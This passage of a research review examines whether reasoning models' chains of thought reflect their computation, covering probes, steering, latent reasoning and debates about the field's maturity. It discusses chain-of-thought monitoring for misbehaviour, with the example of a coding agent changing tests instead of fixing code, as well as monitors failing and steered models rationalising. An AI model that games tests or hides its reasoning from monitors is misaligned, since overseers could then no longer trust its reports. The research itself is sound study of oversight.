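| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were undecided although the probe already gives one answer a high probability. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to option B before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. They describe the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as genuine. That fits R1 well, but GPT-OSS's gap on these hard questions was still about half as large as on the easy ones.

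Which questions count as easy also depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

The study's abstract also says that "aha" moments and changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The detailed results show a weaker pattern. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. These responses still contained about 2 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others.

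The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps counted after a shift. In one case, though, R1 changed its answer just as the probe's reading changed. It had been answering a question about Python 3 as if it were about Python 2, and corrected this at step 38.

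Software can also stop the model once the probe is confident. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The body of the paper reports savings of 68% and 50% for R1, while keeping 97% of the original performance. So even on the hard questions, the model wrote a lot after its answer had become predictable.

Proponents of the rationalisation view can cite the MMLU results, where the model wrote out a deliberation even though the probe could already predict its outcome, while those who think the model deliberates can cite GPQA-Diamond and the Python question. The scratchpad view explains both sets of results, since a model can recall a fact in one forward pass but may need to write out a long calculation.

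"Theater" may also be too strong a word for the easy cases. A person who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly go through the other options before committing to it. Boppana and colleagues themselves offer an innocent explanation: rewarding right answers encourages relevant and mostly accurate text but gives the model no reason to be brief or to announce its answer early.

### Reading the answer or the next word

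A probe might also be detecting the next word rather than a decision about the answer. Just before a model writes "B", its hidden states must contain the information needed to produce "B", even if the text that follows rejects that option.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the option a model was about to mention and the answer it would finally give. They applied the probes to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states on artificial logic puzzles, just before the model first mentioned a wrong option. The probes identified the option it was about to mention 97% of the time but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

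Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using the kind of attention probe that Boppana and colleagues used, and the result reversed. The probe could read the model's final answer much more easily than the option it would mention next, even before the model had referred to any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself. This supports the finding that answers to MMLU questions are readable early. They couldn't determine what caused the reversal, because the model, the task and the type of probe all changed, and they caution that even a strong probe reading doesn't show when a model commits to an answer.

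### Pushing on the early answer

Researchers can test whether an early signal matters by steering the model along the probe's direction. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small non-reasoning models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted their yes-or-no answers very well on most tasks. The probes did less well on logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning helped most.

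Steering often reversed the answers, and the models then produced made-up reasons for the new ones. When one model was steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. But steering rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. A probe predicted the decision with high accuracy before the model generated its first reasoning token. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally declined, but under steering it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

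Both studies demonstrate rationalisation well, but the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. They showed that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the hidden state before the first word had already fixed it. Cox and colleagues have evidence that the answer isn't always fixed by then, even when a probe can read it. On questions about anachronisms, their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the models wrote any text, yet replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half of the answers in every model.

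Some signals inside a model can be read but are hard to use to control it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in chains of thought and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. The probes predicted this well, but steering along a single probe direction did not change the model's behaviour in 11,556 attempts. Steering along a combination of eight directions changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error.

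### When the model cannot answer without writing

Easy questions are the most likely place to find early answers. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only chains of thought that the model had needed in order to reach its answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

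$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence instead of building up slowly. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, this jump came closer to the middle of the chain than to the end, but its position varied more with model family than with task difficulty. It often came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's text and 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's.

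The researchers also altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they altered the text before the boundary, compared with 95% when they altered the text after it. The test makes changes to the later text look a little less harmful, because the model could still read all the earlier steps intact. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so their claim that the later text has little to no influence seems too strong.

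On these problems, the model settles its answer partway through the writing, and the earlier text helps it get there. The text after that point may contribute little to the answer. But that point may just be the sentence where the result of a calculation first appears. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case where the model had already written out the key inference, but the signal in its hidden states rose only when it wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

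Hidden states also contain information about the reasoning that a reader can't get from the text. As the previous section described, Gemini could barely tell essential steps from removable ones. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to tell them apart using only the hidden states at each step, before the model had written the steps that would depend on it. The probes were at least 80% accurate.

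### Three hypotheses and a way to separate them

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), Wenshuo Wang of South China University of Technology argues that researchers should stop treating the written chain of thought as the main thing to study. Wang compares three hypotheses about what contributes most to a model's reasoning.

| Hypothesis | What does most of the work | What it predicts |
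|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden states | Answers often form before the text states them, and changing the right hidden states changes the reasoning even if the text is incomplete or misleading |
| H2 | Visible text | Changing the meaning of a written step has the strongest effect, and answers form as the text develops |
| H0 | Serial computation in any form | The same amount of extra computation brings most of the benefit, whatever form it takes |

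Most experiments can't separate the three hypotheses because they change several things at once. Asking a model to reason step by step gives it meaningful text, more forward passes and different hidden states, so all three predict an improvement. Replacing the words with dots controls for the amount of computation, but if the dots help, the benefit could still come from particular hidden states.

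Wang proposes comparing six conditions:

1. The model works as usual.
2. The experimenter changes the relevant content of the text.
3. The model gets equally long text without that content.
4. The experimenter changes a specific part of the hidden states.
5. The experimenter makes a comparable but irrelevant change to the hidden states.
6. The model gets more computation and no other help.

If condition 2 has an effect that condition 3 lacks, the text's meaning matters, which supports H2. A difference between conditions 4 and 5 supports H1. If condition 6 produces most of the gains seen in the other conditions, H0 is the better explanation. The experimenter should also track when the answer forms and state in advance which results would count against each hypothesis.

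This is a clear improvement on asking whether chain of thought helps. Its weak point is that it separates text from hidden states, even though every token comes from hidden states and then affects later ones. Changing a word can alter the answer only by altering hidden states, so a supporter of H1 could count that result as evidence for H1. Wang objects that H0 can explain almost any result afterwards, and the same objection applies to H1 unless researchers specify which hidden states matter before they run the test.

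### Wang's own experiments

Wang tested the framework on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each hypothesis had its own family of methods, such as structured written steps for H2, steering for H1, and taking the majority answer from several attempts for H0. Wang then compared the best method from each family, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the results on four established tests, which Wang had assigned to categories beforehand.

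| Test | Category assigned beforehand | Winning family | Lead over the runner-up, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (word problems) | Ordinary | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | Visible plan required | Text | 2.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Mostly search | Computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Mixed | No clear winner | 0.6 |

Artificial puzzles built to fit the same four categories gave the same result. The paper also reports that, on GSM8K-Platinum, removing a chosen pattern from the model's hidden states lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a comparable but irrelevant change did. Keeping the pattern and corrupting the text left the model 4.9 points more accurate than doing the reverse. On HotpotQA, keeping the text instead of the pattern gave the higher accuracy, by 1.9 points.

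The interventions are the best part of this evidence, because they test whether the model uses the pattern. The comparison between methods is much weaker evidence. The HotpotQA set-up made a visible plan part of the task, and the MATH set-up included a verifier to rank several attempts, so it is unsurprising that the text-based method did better on the first and the computation-based method did better on the second. The leads are also small. A lead of 3.4 points on a test of 500 problems is 17 problems, and the paper reports its main results without margins of error.

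A more serious problem for any conclusion about reasoning models is that the most successful methods used only about 1.25 to 2.25 times the computation of a direct answer, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The only established test on which hidden-state methods did better consists of school-level word problems. They did worse on competition mathematics, which is much closer to the work reasoning models are meant to do. The results support studying hidden states alongside the text, but they are too narrow to make hidden states the default explanation of long reasoning, and the "Not" in the paper's title is much stronger than they justify.

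### Models built to reason without writing

Some models carry out intermediate steps without producing words at all. Instead of choosing a token, a design called Coconut feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026),

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $e_{t+1}$ is the next input, and $g$ either leaves the hidden state unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. A related design, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into such states. Looped transformers instead run the same layers over the whole sequence several times, an approach similar to the recurrent depth that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses.

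In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) worked out what each approach does best. Suppose a model has to add eight numbers. If it writes out one addition per step, it needs seven steps. A latent model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, so it needs three rounds. The number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of latent rounds grows with the longest chain of operations that depend on each other. If every operation needs the result of the one before, the two numbers are about the same and the latent model loses its advantage.

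Writing out the steps has its own advantage. A model chooses its written tokens partly at random, so it can estimate a quantity by sampling, such as the number of solutions to a logical formula, whereas latent steps involve no random choices. This result and the earlier one both depend on standard but unproved assumptions in complexity theory, and the earlier one also lets the latent network grow with the size of the problem.

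In tests with small trained models, a looped transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a model that wrote 64 steps reached 82.5%. On a task of comparing two strings, 64 written steps did slightly better than eight loops, 94.8% to 90.7%. Each loop recalculates the whole sequence, while each written step adds one token, so these comparisons don't equalise computation in the way Wang recommends.

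Latent models can do multi-step computation without words. This rules out the strongest form of H2, that reasoning has to be verbal. But it doesn't show that a model trained to write out its reasoning also reasons without words, because that model was trained differently and may never have learned to.

It isn't clear that latent models reason through their latent steps. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that these steps sometimes contribute little to the answer and that models can take shortcuts around them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, questions the common assumption that the model uses its latent steps as a scratchpad, and attributes more of its performance to weight changes from training.

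## Why researchers looking at the same models disagree

Researchers have described DeepSeek-R1 in different ways. Kim and colleagues found multiple interacting perspectives in its text. Boppana and colleagues found that on easy questions it kept generating reasoning after its answer had become predictable. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that it could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with nine disks. These findings don't contradict each other, because each team asked a different question.

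### What counts as a scientific question

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up research. He finds it "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to discuss whether they succeed for the wrong reasons. When he talked about the critical papers of summer 2025, he put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes". Subbarao Kambhampati criticised people for being ready to credit models with abilities because the claim might come true later: "That's not science. That is investment." He thinks science has to establish what a system does and can't do.

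So each man thinks the other's work falls short as science, although their aims are compatible. A proof is valid however the model found it. Melanie Mitchell similarly pointed out that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, is useful even though nobody can describe the statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where answers are hard to check. Bubeck's position is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming and weaker in medicine, where a doctor may have to act on a recommendation before anyone knows whether it was right.

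Understanding the text could also help people who only want better models. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, worries that researchers who take the text too seriously will miss other ways to improve the answers.

### A workshop on monitoring

Safety researchers want to use models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, attended a workshop on this subject in July 2026. He wrote that participants generally agreed it was lucky that chains of thought could be monitored at all, since researchers had developed them to improve answers.

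They agreed less about what a chain of thought is. Potts asked them to imagine a model that works out its answer before it writes anything, and suggested that it could still write a chain of thought, as a kind of story about the answer. Most people thought this would be wrong or misleading, because a chain of thought is supposed to help cause the answer. They thought the model should write nothing if the chain of thought has no causal role. They also showed little enthusiasm for having the model explain itself after answering. Potts worried that such explanations would be inaccurate, while others seemed more concerned about adapting their existing monitors.

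The disagreement is partly about definitions. Researchers could agree completely about what happened inside a model and still judge its chain of thought differently. If the model has already arrived at 30 for the triangle's perimeter before it writes out the squares, a supporter of the rationalisation view would call its chain of thought unfaithful, while most people at the workshop would apparently say that it shouldn't have a chain of thought.

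Participants also disagreed about what developers should build. Some wanted models to put all their computation into words, though nobody expected this to be fully achievable. Some even favoured banning recurrent architectures, which can do more computation without writing tokens. Potts replied that a single forward pass already does a lot of computation that never appears as text, and argued for better tools to monitor hidden states instead. He admitted that this conclusion was unsurprising from an interpretability researcher.

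Potts's account is one attendee's impression and doesn't record how many people held each position. It is still useful evidence that people working on the same safety problem can disagree about what the text is for.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Safety researchers increasingly ask whether the text is monitorable, which is a different question from whether it is faithful. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a coding agent changed the tests instead of fixing the program. If the text mentions changing the tests, the reviewer has what they need, even if the text leaves out most of what shaped the agent's code. A faithful text could also be useless to a reviewer without the expertise to follow it.

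In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends on who or what is reading.

They illustrate the difference with two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the first, the model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers removed a direction in its hidden states that was associated with identifying a flaw, and its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases. They take this as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, though the gap from random directions is small. In the second, a panel of three OpenAI models graded the model's analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect.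 The panel could see the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it gave the right grade only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

In the second experiment, the prompt contained an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, and a monitor had to identify when the endorsement had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the network failed.

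The first experiment is a hard test of a monitor because grading a security analysis takes technical skill, and even two human graders with the same information agreed only moderately. The second experiment provides little evidence about the value of the text, since a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have been right every time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other, and the experiments are enough to support that.

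Two groups can read the same findings differently because they judge a chain of thought by different purposes. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought fails as an explanation if it leaves out an important influence on the model's answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching misbehaviour while a model is running. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Barez and colleagues accept that a monitor can benefit from a partly faithful chain of thought.

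*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the paper that set out the research agenda for monitoring, nevertheless describes understanding of the subject as "still in its infancy". It was unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety in any given area. The paper recommends measuring monitorability directly, and checking whether methods that examine the network also pick out the words that a monitor marks as important.

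### Unequal access to models

Researchers also disagree because they can't all examine the same things. Li and colleagues divide what an observer might see into four tiers:

1. Hidden states and other internal computation.
2. The raw chain of thought.
3. A processed version, such as a summary written by another model.
4. An explanation written for the user.

A company can examine all four for its own models. Outsiders can usually examine the first two only for open models, which tend to be smaller or older than the leading commercial ones. For models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, they can examine only the last two.

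This makes some arguments very hard to settle. Bubeck says that newer models don't have the problems Apple found, and anyone who pays for access can check this by giving those models the puzzles. But outsiders can't use those models to repeat the experiments that edit a model's text or read its hidden states. So neither critics nor people who think a finding about R1 is out of date can easily show whether it also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra.

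People may mean different things by "the chain of thought". Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its unit distance proof, but he was referring to the rewritten summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they didn't test how often this happens. Still, someone who mostly reads summaries could easily get a different impression of these models from someone who reads R1's raw text, in which the model often writes "Wait".

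Researchers with access include both supporters and critics. Anthropic published the study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out the hints. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Tal Linzen works at New York University and Google, and his laboratory published results similar to Apple's.

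### Wishful names

Drew McDermott's 1976 essay on his field's bad habits, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programs with parts called "UNDERSTAND". He called such labels "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he said that a researcher who uses one is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead himself most of all.

The same objection applies to labels like "thinking" and "reasoning". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, accept that a young field without a settled vocabulary has to borrow words from elsewhere. But borrowed words bring assumptions, and even a short status label such as "reflecting" or "planning" can make a system seem more transparent than it is. They think such words lead people to defer to a model only if people also believe that the model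 knows better than they do. Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test these effects.

Critics of reasoning models also use loaded words, such as "theater", "decorative", "illusion" and Kambhampati's "mumblings", which suggest a conclusion about what the model is doing. McDermott's advice to use neutral descriptions applies equally to these words. Described neutrally, the finding by Boppana and colleagues is that a probe could predict the answer before a monitor could identify it from the text. That is much harder to object to than the claim that the model was putting on a performance.

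Researchers also disagree about what "reasoning" means. In a survey for a report by the professional society AAAI (2025), respondents chose which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. About 57% chose having several steps, 37% chose guaranteed correctness, and 73% chose the ability to provide explanations. A chain of thought has several steps, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct, and researchers dispute whether it provides an explanation. Two people could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model reasons.

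### How people read the text

Many of the views begin with someone reading a chain of thought and noticing what it resembles. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences influence later ones. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy word problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later "target" sentence. If the target's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the removed sentence.

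Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which affected it. Participants had to pick that one, and were shown how the target would begin without it. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Neither a background in science or technology nor familiarity with this kind of text made a difference. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

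In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model instead began to say what it should find first. Removing the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, which is a natural choice, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the question.

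The example also shows a limitation of the test. A reader who chooses the sentence containing the number has understood the logic of the solution but failed to predict which deletion would change the next sentence. Changing the next sentence is only one way a text can affect a model. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing only one may change nothing, even though the model needs the fact.

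Accuracy also differed greatly between the models. Participants were right 38% of the time on R1's text and 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance. So readers can detect some of the structure in R1's text, but with Qwen's they tended to pick plausible sentences that had no effect. Levy and colleagues didn't test researchers, and they note that the result may not apply to commercial models. Still, the study is a good reason to be cautious about views based mainly on how the text reads. Having another model read the text may not help, since Gemini could barely pick out the essential steps in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments.

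Seeing the reasoning text can also make people trust an answer more, as *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found. The raw text would have taken too long to read, so for the longer version of the reasoning, the researchers had a model reduce it to three reasons, written in the first person as if it were "figuring things out in the moment". Some of the added trust may therefore come from the style they asked for. Many commercial users also see a rewritten version, so the result may be more relevant to them than a test with raw text would be.

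### What 1,000 papers do with the text

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They sorted the papers into five levels.

| Level | What the paper does with the chain of thought | Share of papers |
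|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim about interpretability | 63.1% (levels 0 and 1 together) |
| 1 | Mentions interpretability only as background or framing | |
| 2 | Shows the text to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | Treats the text as an account of the model's process in its main method, for example to diagnose errors | 18.6% |
| 4 | Relies on the text for safety, or to argue that a system is fit to use | 3.1% |

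The main test for placing a paper in level 3 or 4 was whether one of its methods or safety arguments would fail if the text were proven not to reflect the model's computation. Those two levels make up 21.7% of the papers, and the monthly figures did not decline over the period.

The share was higher in some high-stakes areas: 14 of 35 papers on medicine (40%), 14 of 37 on autonomous systems (38%) and 3 of 13 on law and finance (23%). These samples are small, so even if they were random samples of their fields, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide: about 26% to 56% for medicine, 24% to 54% for autonomous systems and 8% to 50% for law and finance. Medicine and autonomous systems seem to be above average, but 13 papers are too few to conclude much about law and finance.

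GPT-4o classified the 1,000 papers from excerpts of up to 12,000 characters, selected partly by searching for words related to interpretability. As a check, a person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels were within one level of each other 80% of the time, but that is a generous standard because the headline figure depends on telling level 2 from level 3.

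GPT-4o put 10 papers in levels 3 or 4 that the person did not. If it used those levels at the same rate as in the full set, for about 22 of the 100 papers, the person disagreed with nearly half of those ratings. The true share of papers in levels 3 or 4 could therefore be well below 21.7%, but it's hard to say by how much because Barez and colleagues don't report how many papers the person put in those levels and GPT-4o did not.

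Most of these 10 papers used the text in a method, for example as a basis for rewards in training, without claiming that it explained the model. The person put nine of them in level 0. But GPT-4o seems to have followed its instructions, which listed rewarding individual steps as an example of level 3. It is harder to decide whether such a method depends on faithful text. A developer can reward well-written steps because this improves the answers, whether or not the steps describe what the network computes.

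Level 4 raises a similar difficulty because it includes papers that use the text for monitoring. If Emmons and colleagues are right, a monitor can work without a complete account of the computation, so some of those papers might survive the imaginary proof.

The audit is therefore decent evidence that relying on the text is common in published work, but it can't show what the researchers believe. Researchers who write a level 3 paper may never have considered whether the text is faithful, or may doubt that it is and use it because nothing better is available. Someone who writes a level 0 paper may be convinced that models think in words and have had no reason to mention it.

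Barez and colleagues also looked at 276 papers that had interpretability as a central goal. Chains of thought were absent from 165 of them, so at least in this sample, most work on explaining models did not deal with the text that others were reading. Another 20 papers used chains of thought to interpret the model, and only five studied the chains of thought themselves.

### What surveys have asked

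Surveys could reveal beliefs that papers leave out, but existing ones cover broader subjects. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, when reasoning models were still new. About 59% said reasoning was lacking in current systems, and 29% considered those systems intelligent. The 16% whose research goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call current ones intelligent. This fits the idea that researchers' aims and judgements are related, but it doesn't show which comes first. People who are impressed by current systems may be more likely to want to build intelligent ones.

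An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closer to the question of faithfulness. Of the 912 AI researchers who answered one of its questions, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. They answered before the first reasoning models appeared, so they can't have been reacting to the texts those models write.

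No one seems to have published a survey of researchers' views on whether a reasoning model's text describes how it reached its answer. It is therefore unclear how many researchers hold each of the five views, or whether most hold any of them firmly. The papers with the boldest titles may represent only a small part of the field.

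## What the disagreement shows about the maturity of interpretability

More than two years after the first reasoning model appeared, researchers still defend at least five views of what these models are doing. Some people conclude that nobody understands the models very well. In steps, the argument is:

1. A mature science of reasoning models would have ruled out most of these views.
2. Researchers have not ruled out most of them.
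3. So the science is immature.

Interpretability is probably still immature, but the number of competing views is weak evidence for that. Mature sciences sometimes keep several models of the same thing, and a young field can agree on something false. The dispute is also about chains of thought, which most of the interpretability papers that Barez and colleagues audited didn't address, so it reveals little about how well researchers understand other parts of a network.

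### Kuhn's idea of a field without a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of examples, methods and standards. They use it to decide which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools start from different foundations and collect different facts. Early students of electricity, for example, disagreed about whether attraction or conduction was the basic phenomenon, so each school explained the effects it considered basic well but had trouble with the rest.

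Olah, Cammarata and colleagues applied this description to interpretability in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of networks that classify images. They wrote that researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn still thought the field had no established paradigm. They pointed out that physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against a specific rival because they know which hypotheses are serious. But a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines would not have thought of nuclear physics. If interpretability is in that position, the right view may not be among the current five.

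Daniel Tan's essay *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses computer chips to show that better access wouldn't be enough. Engineers understand a microprocessor at every level, but someone who tried to work out its design by disabling parts would learn very little without better concepts.

In the blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that the field has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience. This paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things, that many neurons can share one representation, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Sharkey thinks that there have been two waves of work within it and that the second is now in crisis. In replies to readers, Sharkey accepted that the question is subjective, and that the field may look pre-paradigmatic to people who see it as a branch of machine learning.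 Whether the field is called pre-paradigmatic matters little, since both sides think its present concepts have serious problems.

### Sciences that keep several models

The argument's first premise is that a mature science settles on one account. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that this is often impossible. No model of a population can be as general, realistic and precise as biologists would like, so they build several, each lacking in at least one of these respects. When models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of the simplifications. The philosopher Hasok Chang goes further, arguing that scientists should deliberately maintain several systems of ideas because each can lead to discoveries that the others wouldn't.

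Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give an example from physics. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian form and a Hamiltonian form, which describe the world in different terms. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian form starts from the difference between two kinds of energy and the Hamiltonian form from their sum:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

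Here $x$ is how far the weight is from its resting point, $v$ is its velocity and $p$ its momentum. The two forms also have different rules for calculating how the weight moves. But both give the equation $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, where $\ddot{x}$ is the acceleration, so no experiment could favour one over the other.

The five views are not related in this way, since nobody can translate the rationalisation view into the scratchpad view, and in some experiments the two lead to different expectations. The five views are a little more like Levins's models, because each leaves out something that another includes. But Levins's biologists chose their simplifications knowingly, while supporters of the five views rarely say what their view leaves out or where it stops applying. Chang's advice is a good reason not to drop any of the views too early, though keeping a view is only useful if it leads to experiments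 that could show it is wrong.

### Sorting the views by level

Perhaps the views answer different questions and so don't compete. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition gives the total that a customer owes. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementational level covers the wheels or circuits that carry it out. Two people can describe the machine at different levels and both be right.

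The illusion view belongs mostly to the computational level, because Apple's puzzles test which problems a model can solve. The dual-process and society views describe a procedure, so they are algorithmic. The scratchpad view covers two levels, since the idea that text stores intermediate results is algorithmic and the theorems about a fixed number of layers concern implementation. The rationalisation view is about whether the text correctly describes the procedure, whatever that procedure is, so it doesn't fit any of the levels.

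Sorting the answers by level removes some apparent conflicts. For example, a model could use its text as working memory and still fail on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many disks. But an answer at one level can rule out an answer at another. If a network has too few layers to finish a calculation in one pass, it can't have finished it before writing anything.

Many interpretability researchers have hoped to find one correct division of a network into parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, called this "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think it is a mistake to look for a single correct division. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues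 would judge a division of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the model. By that standard, researchers could keep several of the five views, but they would have to show that each one helps with at least one of these aims.

### Models that change faster than the studies

Reasoning models also change quickly. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times since Apple tested it on the puzzles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad review of mechanistic interpretability published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think the gap between the models and researchers' understanding of them is growing. One of the field's more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger.

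Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if different networks tend to develop the same internal parts, researchers could apply what they learn about one model to the next. Otherwise, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

The pace of change may explain why understanding is immature, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers continue to disagree about the original R1, which hasn't changed and which anyone can still run.

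### Where the views conflict

Two views really conflict only if they predict different results for some experiment. The table shows what each of the five views predicts for five experiments, most of which are described in earlier sections. "Silent" means the view is compatible with any result. A dagger (†) marks an entry inferred from a view's general claims. The other entries are based on what the view's supporters have said or directly tested.

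| Experiment | Dual-process | Scratchpad | Illusion | Rationalisation | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with filler | Predicts a loss on hard problems† | Forbids full recovery on long chains of dependent steps | Silent† | Predicts little loss† | Predicts a loss† |
| Alter one step | Predicts a changed answer on hard problems† | Predicts a changed answer if later steps use it† | Silent | Predicts the same answer† | Predicts a changed answer if it removes an objection† |
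| Allow more tokens | Predicts gains mainly on hard problems | Predicts gains on long chains of dependent steps | Forbids success beyond some level of complexity | Silent† | Silent† |
| Read the answer early | Predicts early answers only on easy problems† | Forbids early answers on long chains of dependent steps† | Silent† | Predicts early answers | Forbids an answer fixed before the debate† |
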